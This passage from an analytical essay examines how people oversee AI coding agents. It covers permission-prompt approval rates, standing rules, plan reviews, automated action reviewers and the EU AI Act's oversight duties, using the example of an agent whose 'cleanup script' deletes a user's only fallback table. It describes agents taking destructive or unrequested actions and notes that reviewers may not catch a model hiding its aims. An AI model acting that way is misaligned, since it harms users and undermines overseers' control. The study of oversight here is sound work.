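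Participants who found the error spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it. They spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and they didn't type faster or move the cursor more. So a log full of keystrokes is weak evidence that anyone was evaluating the work. A visible failure may have helped participants catch silent errors for a while. They caught half of the silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. With so few tasks, that difference is at most suggestive.

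Better displays don't reliably fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer summary of what an agent had done and assumed, and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the project's earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. They had approved the process instead of checking the result.

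Approval can happen without any act. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's agent Operator, and letting the playback continue counted as approving what the agent did. Under such a rule, a person who looks out of the window approves everything that happens meanwhile. She hasn't consented to any of it in the ordinary sense, unless she knew the rule and chose to let the agent carry on. Hossain and colleagues summarise the experiment's results as mixed, because overseeing an agent helped people avoid manipulative websites but also narrowed their attention.

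### What a 97% approval rate proves

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people are clicking reflexively, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That weakens the argument, because people who read every prompt carefully would also approve most safe commands.

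Two hypothetical overseers each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful. One reads every prompt and refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that she finds unnecessary. The other reads very little and refuses on a whim.

| | Harmful prompts refused (of 10) | Harmless prompts refused (of 990) | Prompts approved (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer | 10 | 20 | 970, or 97% |
| Careless overseer | 1 | 29 | 970, or 97% |

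Their approval rates are identical, although one of them stopped every harmful command and the other let nine through. A perfect overseer, who refused the 10 harmful prompts and nothing else, would have approved 99%. In general, if *h* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful prompts that a person refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses, her approval rate is

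(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h*(1 − *d*).

When *h* is very small, the second term is close to zero, and the approval rate depends almost entirely on how she treats harmless prompts. That makes the rate a poor measure of *d*, which is what matters for safety. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people have become less careful or that agents now propose fewer things people object to. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are able to refuse, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

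Despite its faults, the tester experiment is better evidence than the approval rate because the researchers knew which prompt was harmful and so could measure *d* directly.

Asking people how they decide gives a more varied picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimming them and 20.6% approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People seldom exaggerate their own carelessness in self-reports like these.

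The answers also suggest that users pay more attention to some requests than others, with about three quarters of respondents checking more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or extra privileges. A user who approves fifty requests to read a file and stops at the deletion would have a very high approval rate and be doing her job well. But her method depends on recognizing the deletion from the prompt, and Maya's prompt looked like routine housekeeping. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

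### Deciding once for every command

Many users no longer answer each prompt individually. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. The company also found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

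One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees explained the appeal of letting an agent act without prompts: otherwise, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But doing so is also risky, as 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files involved users who had let the agent act this way.

In one way, a standing rule puts the user closer to the agent's actions than a keypress does, because she has at least made a decision. Bratman counts a general policy, such as always wearing a seat belt, as a kind of intention. Someone who writes "allow anything in Python" may intend that the agent choose its own commands, and she knows she is leaving that choice to it. Maya, who clicked through prompts without reading them, hadn't decided anything about who should choose.

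But the user intends the policy only under its general description, so she has no intention about a particular script she has never heard of. Her consent may also have limits that aren't in the rule, just as the parent's signature covered the museum but not the gliding. Permission to "use whatever commands you need to move the table" doesn't obviously include destroying the only thing she could go back to.

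People who can set rules in advance often put off the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, including spending money and deleting things.

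The second group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. Under those rules, participants were asked about 199 excessive actions and approved 133 of them, or 67%. The people who judged every action approved 40% of the same kinds of action. The comparison doesn't prove that writing rules made anyone laxer, because the second group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. But participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group.

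Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and making a commitment. In Bratman's terms, "never delete anything" settles a question in advance, as an intention does, while "ask me before deleting anything" leaves it open. A person who then answers the prompt without thinking has passed up two chances to settle the question. Participants felt highly in control under every arrangement, including the one that let the most actions through.

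Fatigue can't have affected these results much either, since there were only 18 actions and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Not all the approvals were mistakes. In the group that judged every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. The prompts described each action in plain language, so some participants probably understood the extra step and were happy with it. They consented to the idea, and perhaps endorsed it, after the agent had come up with it. Since no real money or messages were involved, we can't tell how many would have done the same with their own bank account.

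### What an unread approval contributes

Maya's approvals contributed to moving the table even though she hadn't read the prompts. She pressed the key to keep the work going because she intended the move. Each keypress, described as keeping the work going, was an intentional part of carrying out her plan. It also gave the agent evidence that she was still there and hadn't called off the job. If she and the agent shared an intention to move the table, answering prompts was one way she acted on it.

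The deletion is different because she neither endorsed it nor intended that it happen. She consented to it only in the sense that she let the agent take its next step, whatever that was. So her approval did not make the deletion something she and the agent intended together, on either Bratman's theory or Gilbert's. Her keypress still removed the restriction on the command and authorised it, and she has to answer for the loss.

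An approval is also supposed to give the other party information, and it gives very little if the overseer hasn't read what she is approving. Suppose one proposed step in ten clashes with something the overseer wants, and she approves 97% of the steps that don't clash and, like the testers, 86.4% of those that do. Her approval then lowers the chance that a given step clashes only from 10% to 9%. If she read well enough to refuse nine clashing steps out of ten, her approval would lower it to about 1%. An agent that treats both approvals as proof of agreement will be badly wrong about the less careful overseer, and Bratman's common knowledge can't be based on an approval she would have given almost regardless of whether the step clashed.

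Maya can approve a step without reading the prompt and still intend it, if she settled on it beforehand. In the amended session, she had read the plan, objected to one step and accepted the rest. If the agent then asks to point the application at the new database, she can press the key without reading the prompt and still be carrying out her earlier intention, provided that the agent is doing what they agreed. She doesn't need to make a new decision. But an unread keypress can only carry out an intention she already has. On Friday, the agent will ask in its last prompt whether anything is missing from the new table, and she can't answer that without looking.

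## Where human and agent adjust to each other

Approvals as automatic as Maya's can't show whether an overseer and an agent are adjusting to each other. Bratman's mutual responsiveness is easier to look for across whole sessions and months of use, as people change how they supervise, agents stop to ask questions, and the two pass plans back and forth.

### How supervision changes with practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It draws on interactive Claude Code sessions, including one sample of 500,000, and on 998,481 individual actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public API. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but nearly all of those involved software. The API data covers more kinds of work but consists only of isolated actions.

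Among people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without any manual approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when it finishes, asks something or is stopped.)

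Anthropic interprets these two trends as a change of strategy. Newcomers approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would mean that experienced users have adjusted to the agent and are still paying attention.

The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If interruptions depended only on whether auto-approval is on, and both kinds of session had equally many turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with it on and 1% with it off. That gap would be surprisingly wide, but a smaller one would not raise the overall rate from 5% to 9% as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks or have a better sense of when to step in, and only the second would be a sign of closer supervision.

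The experienced users were also unusually active. The study tracked accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study was published had averaged about five a day. The trend may partly reflect differences between enthusiasts and everyone else. It also predates the automated checks that are now the default.

On the public interface, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude made these judgements and sometimes wrongly concluded that a person was involved. People therefore seem less involved in the tasks that give an agent the most room to depart from their plans.

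### Who stops whom, and why

Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
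| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

The researchers checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading users' sessions. Because Claude was explaining its own stops, a bias toward flattering explanations would be hard to detect.

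If the classifications are roughly right, many of these stops look more like partnership than anything in Maya's original session. An agent that offers a choice of approaches lets the user decide how to pursue the goal. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

The balance was different in independent data. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted agents in 4.5%. In about 46% of turns, users pushed back after the turn was over by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

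These developers were early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code. Language models identified the pushback, and sessions that users abandoned completely may be missing. So the dataset can't show how often agents ask questions in general. But if the pushback figure is roughly right, most corrections come between turns, where a count of interruptions misses them.

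### Why people reject plans

Anthropic reported in August that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This may be because plans are clearer. A plan can describe a step in ordinary language, such as "delete the old copy", while a permission prompt shows a command. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer bad requests when the prompt included more explanation, so clarity probably contributes to the difference.

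Agents also rarely present finished plans (about once every 670 actions in Baumann and colleagues' data), so people have little chance to get used to them. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

Rejecting a plan wastes little because the work hasn't started. Presenting a finished plan accounts for 0.1% of all actions in SWE-chat, but it was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions. Baumann and colleagues infer that users often step in just as planning turns into execution. Some of these interruptions may be rejected plans, if the software logs a rejected plan as an interruption.

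Plans may also be wrong more often, because each one contains many decisions. If users objected to each step independently, at the rate they refuse permission requests, they would reject 19% of seven-step plans. A plan would need about 16 steps for the rejection rate to reach 39%. Plan steps are probably more contentious than the average permission request, since many requests concern routine commands. People are also likely to ask for a plan when the task is unclear, which is when xAI recommends one.

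Users may also feel that the plan is theirs to decide. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to judge who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

The number of decisions in a plan and its timing seem the strongest explanations, but nobody has separated them experimentally. Researchers could do so by showing people the same single step, in the same words, either before the work or during it. The 39% probably includes small amendments like Maya's, and it doesn't show that people reject the plans they should.

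### What people contribute to a plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people know when to trust an agent's plan. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as banking and travel. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. Participants were right about whether to trust a plan about half the time, no better than if they had trusted every original plan. On the flawed plans, no group was right more than 27% of the time.

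About half of the participants could edit the plans, and most of them did. On average, their edits made the plans slightly worse, mainly by spoiling good ones. But edits improved one flawed plan, which had combined two actions in a single step, causing the agent to carry out only one of them. Editing raised the share of correct results on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%.

The researchers had chosen the tasks, so participants were proofreading and had no private plans for the agent to miss. Maya's amendment added something only she knew, and a shared intention depends more on contributions like hers than on proofreading.

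In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to hers. They asked 24 spreadsheet users to do open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday. Each person did one task with an agent that asked questions and proposed a plan, and a similar one with an agent that started work at once.

Participants answered 88 of the planning agent's 99 questions. They expressed 44% of their requirements in these answers, and only 14% after seeing the agent's edits. With the other agent, they expressed 41% after seeing its edits. Yet only 10 of the 24 participants changed the planning agent's first plan, and only 2 edited it directly on the screen, although 14 praised the option to do so.

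So people mostly adjusted the plan by answering questions. They preferred the planning agent on most measures of collaboration, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same. That similarity may understate the practical value of planning together, because the tasks took about 15 minutes and a poor result had no consequences, whereas Maya lost her only fallback over one missed requirement.

### Being asked and feeling understood

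Mozannar and colleagues hoped planning together would let the user monitor the agent less closely afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people may relax their monitoring whether or not they should.

In one study, 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Half got a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install it personally. A flawed recommendation could follow that preference and still miss the deadline.

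People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their needs better, though they didn't trust it significantly more. They reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't answered any. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Acceptance of correct recommendations rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 76%, so the questions made people more accepting but no better at telling good recommendations from bad.

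They missed errors more often in the parts the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with an error there and 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

This complicates the amended version of Maya's session, where the agent asked whether anyone would still be writing to the old table. The question improved the plan, but it could also have left her feeling that the old table was taken care of, making her less likely to notice a mistake about it later. If she has time to check only one part of the work, she might check how the agent handled that table.

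Agents can also fail to ask when they should. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell incomplete programming instructions from complete ones. Newer models also do worse when a task unfolds over a conversation. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user revealed a programming task's requirements gradually and criticised the work along the way. The strongest models succeeded about half as often as when they received the same tasks in full at the start.

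### Common ground and shared awareness

Psychologists call the common knowledge between partners their *common ground*. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested it with a puzzle. One partner saw a target pattern and told the other which four of 24 pieces to place, and where. Each of 40 people played one role, and GPT-4.1, now an old model, played the other.

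Pairs solved more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the board. But they didn't become more accurate over four puzzles with the same pieces, although human pairs usually do. When people giving instructions couldn't see the board, they often adopted labels the model had introduced, such as "ID16". Human partners tend to work out such names together, but here the people did much of the adapting. Similarly, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found in real conversation logs that people were three times as likely as language models to clarify something and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request.

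Research on teams divides *situation awareness* into noticing what matters, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) cites a definition of *shared* awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. On Tuesday, Maya didn't notice the command, her agent didn't understand what the old table was for, and neither foresaw that she would need it.

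Permission prompts do little to help people project what an agent's actions will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that people who approve one action at a time have to imagine each action's later effects for themselves, which is tiring and often inaccurate. It proposes letting people explore simulated outcomes before they decide.

Even good shared awareness may not last. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that theories of teamwork expect partners to understand each other better as they exchange information, which assumes that each partner stays much the same. But an agent can change its plan midway or be changed by an update. They warn that a person can therefore be losing effective oversight of an agent even while the two share awareness. Their argument is theoretical, but it would apply to Maya if she agreed a plan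 with the agent and then went to lunch.

### What an interruption shows

Interruptions can seem like evidence of a shared plan, because to interrupt usefully, a person has to follow the work, know what should happen and care enough to step in. A captain who corrects the course, for example, is sailing with her crew.

An interruption can also show that the human's and agent's plans had diverged. In one of Baumann and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to update a project's README, the file that introduces the project to readers. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The user and agent may still have shared the aim, but at that moment they had no common plan for reaching it.

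Corrections also tend to accompany failure. *SWE-Together* (2026) recreates real programming sessions with a simulated user, and agents that needed more correction performed much worse. This suggests that frequent correction is not a sign of close partnership.

Sometimes an overseer interrupts because their plan has changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) studies interruptions in which people add to a request, revise it or withdraw it. Such interruptions would be needed even if the overseer's and agent's plans had fitted perfectly until then. And when someone stops an agent because it is slow, as in some of the 17% in Anthropic's table, the interruption may have nothing to do with either party's plan. The absence of interruptions is no better as evidence of whether their plans fit, since Maya never interrupted.

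In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 tasks with a web agent and measured each person's "handback rate", the share of interventions after which the agent resumed work. Some people stepped in early and briefly, then handed control back, while others stepped in late and finished the job themselves. Handing back control shows that a person still expects the agent to do its part, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned from the correction.

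### Asking overseers to predict the next step

A more direct test would be to stop a session at random moments, before the agent's next step appears, and ask the overseer what she thinks the agent will do and what she wants it to do. Researchers have asked the first question about simpler agents. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people watched a scripted agent move around a grid and then predicted its next five steps.

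Prediction alone isn't enough, because a soldier may predict an enemy's next move very well. The second question shows whether the overseer's plan and the agent's actually fit:

| | She wants the step the agent takes | She wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| She predicted the step | The plans fit, and she knows it | The plans clash, and she knows it |
| She didn't predict it | The plans fit by luck, or she had left the choice to the agent | The plans have come apart without her knowing |

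If people mostly interrupt steps they had predicted and didn't want, they are following the agent's plan closely enough to correct it. If they mostly interrupt after a surprise, they are only then discovering that the agent's plan conflicts with their own. Asking them again a few steps later what they expect the agent to do and what they want it to do would show whether the interruption had brought the two plans back into agreement.

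The moments have to be random because the worst clashes may never cause an interruption. Just before the prompt headed "run cleanup script", Maya would probably have predicted that the agent would tidy up some temporary files. Its next step was actually to delete the old copy, which she would have said she wanted to keep until Friday.

Anyone can guess that a coding agent is about to read a file, so researchers should compare an overseer's score on the test with that of someone who has seen only the original request. They should also ask about the consequences of the agent's commands as well as the commands themselves. The questions would make people more attentive, so researchers would have to ask them sparingly.

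Mutual responsiveness also requires the agent to adjust to the overseer, so it should need to predict what she would object to and why. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when people would step in, and users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But an agent can predict an objection, like a keypress, without knowing the plan behind it.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tried to capture the plan as well. Their system worked out from each of 89 recorded sessions what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what would prompt each request, then used this to write the user's next reply. A language model compared these replies with the real ones and scored their similarity at 53 out of 100, or 45 when the system had to write three replies in a row. The system drew on the whole recording, including later messages that an agent in a live session would not yet have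 seen.

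## How oversight would be designed under each view

Even an agent that could predict most of Maya's objections would need to know when to consult her and what it may do without asking. The four positions imply different answers. Baum and colleagues propose their own design, but the philosophers behind the other positions weren't writing about software, so the designs for those positions are inferences from their theories.

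### Four ways to move the table

If good oversight means fitting plans together, Maya needs a plan she can edit, and the agent needs to know her own plans. An ordinary plan review does little to reveal them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pre-commitment, which would help: people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. Before seeing the agent's plan, Maya could write down what she will need from the old and new tables that week, and she would probably think of Friday. The agent could then work without interruption until one of its subplans changed in a way that affected hers. Switching the application over a day early might affect her plans, but copying the rows in batches instead of all at once wouldn't. When a change does affect them, the agent should show her only what has changed, because she is likely to skim a plan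 she has already read.

A design based on joint commitment would start with explicit terms that name the job (the customer table and no other), define when it is finished, require the agent to keep the old copy until Maya confirms that nothing is missing, and let her stop the work at any time. Neither party could change the terms without telling the other, and silence wouldn't count as agreement. This is stricter than Bratman's requirement that their plans fit together. Suppose the terms require the agent to compare row counts, and it finds a more thorough test. If the test doesn't affect Maya's plans, the agent has no reason to consult her under Bratman's theory, but under Gilbert's it would have to ask, unless the terms left the method open. Maya would have to give notice too. If she decided on Thursday that she no longer needed the fallback, she would change the terms instead of leaving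 the agent to guess. Since it is doubtful that an agent can owe her anything, the terms would have to be enforced some other way, such as by locking the old table.

Under the third view, Maya directs the work, so the agent needs a clear mandate with limits. She might write, "Move the customer table so that the reports stop timing out. Choose your own method, but leave the old copy alone, and ask me before you touch any other table." The mandate should state the purpose so that the agent can notice when a step would defeat it, as Roth's driver does. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a mandate of this kind for the company's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Codex may contact the internet addresses that OpenAI expects it to need, may not contact those OpenAI has ruled out, and must get approval for unfamiliar ones. The approval rule matters because nobody can list in advance everything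 an agent might try to do.

A design based on control would rely less on the agent's understanding. Maya's employer could give the agent a database account that can copy tables but not delete them, require it to stop if the row counts differ, and have someone inspect the record afterwards. Gaube and colleagues would divide this work into layers. One person watches the job and can halt it, another looks for patterns across many jobs and changes the system, and a compliance officer checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. The compliance officer might object to a deletion Maya was happy with, for example because a contract required the company to keep customer records for a year.

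### What each request costs

All four designs send the agent back to a person at some point, and each request uses up some of that person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what follows from this. The chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *ℓ* is the number of requests she has dealt with and *C* is her capacity, the number she can handle before her attention starts to fail. Up to that point she catches everything. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20%. With a capacity of 25, she would be fully reliable at the 25th request, 60% reliable at the 45th and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

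Turan applied the formula to 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. A combination of fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk, and a guard sent every action above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold meant asking her more often. Turan counted wrongly allowing a catastrophic action as 50 times worse than bothering the reviewer with a safe one. With a tireless reviewer, those costs favoured asking about almost everything. With one who tires, the safest policy was to ask less:

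| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that these results are about a model. Nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers, and the conclusion that too many requests reduce safety follows largely from assuming that reviewers tire this way. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions. When three simulated reviewers with different attitudes judged the same actions, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. The best shares in the table are probably far too high for ordinary work, because two thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or should have been blocked.

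A smaller example shows what causes the effect. Its numbers are invented, but the formula is not. Maya's agent proposes 100 steps, and every tenth one is harmful. She has the capacity to handle 20 requests.

| What the agent asks about | Harmful steps it asks about | Harmful steps she stops, on average | Harmful steps that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 20 steps | 8 | 8 | 2 |
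| All 100 steps | 10 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

If the agent asks about every step, Maya stops the harmful steps at positions 10 and 20, has an 80% chance of stopping the one at position 30, and has a 20% chance of stopping each one from position 60 onwards. Asking about 20 well-chosen steps instead more than halves the number of harmful steps that get through.

But an agent that asks less often has to be good at recognising which steps to ask about, and a poor filter would let through a step like "run cleanup script". If the agent picked 20 steps at random, on average only two would be harmful, and the other eight harmful steps would go ahead without Maya seeing them, which is worse than asking about everything. In this example, selective asking is better than asking about everything only if the selection includes at least five of the ten harmful steps. Extra requests do damage here when harmless ones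 use up the attention that a harmful one needed. Tiredness alone doesn't make them dangerous, because even a tired reviewer stops some harmful steps.

The model also assumes that the reviewer is perfect at the start of the day, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If Maya were only 17% as reliable as the formula predicts throughout the day, 8.6 harmful steps would get through with selective asking and 9.2 with asking about everything. Sending fewer requests helps very little if she barely reads them, so the requests also need to be ones she can understand and has a reason to read.

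### Software that answers the prompts

Another response is to have an automated check handle most requests instead of the overseer. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made such a check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Actions that only read files run without this check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review later. The check approves or blocks most other actions. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

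The check has to balance interruptions against missed dangers. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reviews whatever the filter stopped. In Anthropic's tests on its employees' work, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. But the slower stage also released some actions the filter had correctly stopped, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the company's small set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

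Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, to see how the check performs in use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 out of 10 for severity. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

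Maya's deletion is close to the kind of harm being counted, since she approved it but never asked for it. But the comparison covers only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 of every million manual sessions and 3,000 of every million automated ones, perhaps because automated sessions run longer. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions per million with manual approval and 72 with the check. The check's advantage could equally be larger than the comparison shows, and the announcement doesn't give the figures needed to tell.

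The users also weren't randomly assigned. The check was still optional in May and June, so people who turned it on may have differed from those who didn't, and all of them had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic was again promoting its own product, and reported in the same announcement that business customers who adopted the check submitted about 25% more code changes. Still, the result agrees with the tester experiment, which didn't depend on flagged sessions. Together they make it plausible that the check is safer than the approvals people usually give, but they don't show that it is safer than a careful overseer.

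### Is anything still shared?

Suppose Maya types her request with the check turned on and does nothing more until the job is finished. The approvals she used to give without reading told the agent very little about her plans, so little is lost when the check replaces them. But they were also her only part in the work. Without them she is like Abel, who told the painters what to do and never picked up a brush. It is therefore doubtful that she and the agent are moving the table together.

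The check can't supply what is missing on Bratman's theory, because it compares the agent's commands with what Maya has typed, not with a plan she has kept to herself. On Gilbert's theory, it is unclear whether the check could agree to things on her behalf, as a secretary accepts meetings for a manager. The manager knows roughly what she has handed over, but someone who starts a session with the default settings may not know that she has handed over anything. The check's approval can still authorise a step, as the bank manager's stamp does in Shapiro's example.

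Whatever Maya and the agent share must then come from the plan she reviewed, the questions she answered and the steps the agent brings back to her. A block can even lead to a conversation that a permission prompt did not. If the check had stopped the deletion on Tuesday, the agent might have asked whether she still needed the old copy. Or it might have renamed the old table and carried on, in which case her fallback would have survived but neither of them would have learned that their plans clashed.

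### What other platforms leave to people

Other companies have similar arrangements. OpenAI's Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files but can't reach the internet. In April 2026, OpenAI added a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. The feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

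Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. In a separate test on artificial cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer gives no guarantee and doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides what it is trying to do.

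Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a reviewer that is now the default for new users of Cursor, another coding tool. The reviewer is more lenient when less is at stake, and it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, which could have made a difference with Maya's cleanup script. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures can't be used to rank Cursor against Codex, because the two products send different kinds of actions to review.

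In all these systems, people set limits in advance, software handles most requests, and a person reviews only the rest. In Turan's model, anyone could easily handle three interruptions in 10,000 actions. But the model leaves out what the overseer knows when a request arrives. A person who is asked one question after thousands of actions may be rested and attentive and still have no idea what the agent has been doing. The rarer the requests, the more context each one needs. For Maya, "Delete the old customer table?" would be a poor question after a long silence. A better one would add that this is the last remaining copy of the old data, and that the agent has compared the row counts but not the contents.

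### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
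- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Moving a customer table would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 14 is a useful comparison for Maya's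 case but probably doesn't apply to her.

Article 14 is closest to the control design. It doesn't mention the system knowing the overseer's plans or the two agreeing. It also doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it seems to allow automated checks as long as people can still oversee the system effectively. The power to reverse an output is harder to provide for an agent. An overseer can reject a recommendation after reading it, but she can't reverse a deletion unless someone has kept a copy. For actions like that, she needs to be able to override the agent before it acts.

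### Where the designs agree and conflict

None of the four positions gives much support to asking Maya about every routine command. An automatic yes doesn't fit two plans together or commit her to anything, and a director who must approve each step hasn't really delegated the work. All four do support putting the purpose in writing, consulting someone before an irreversible step, and letting Maya stop the agent without having to persuade it. They come apart when something unexpected happens:

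| | Fitting plans | Joint commitment | Direction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
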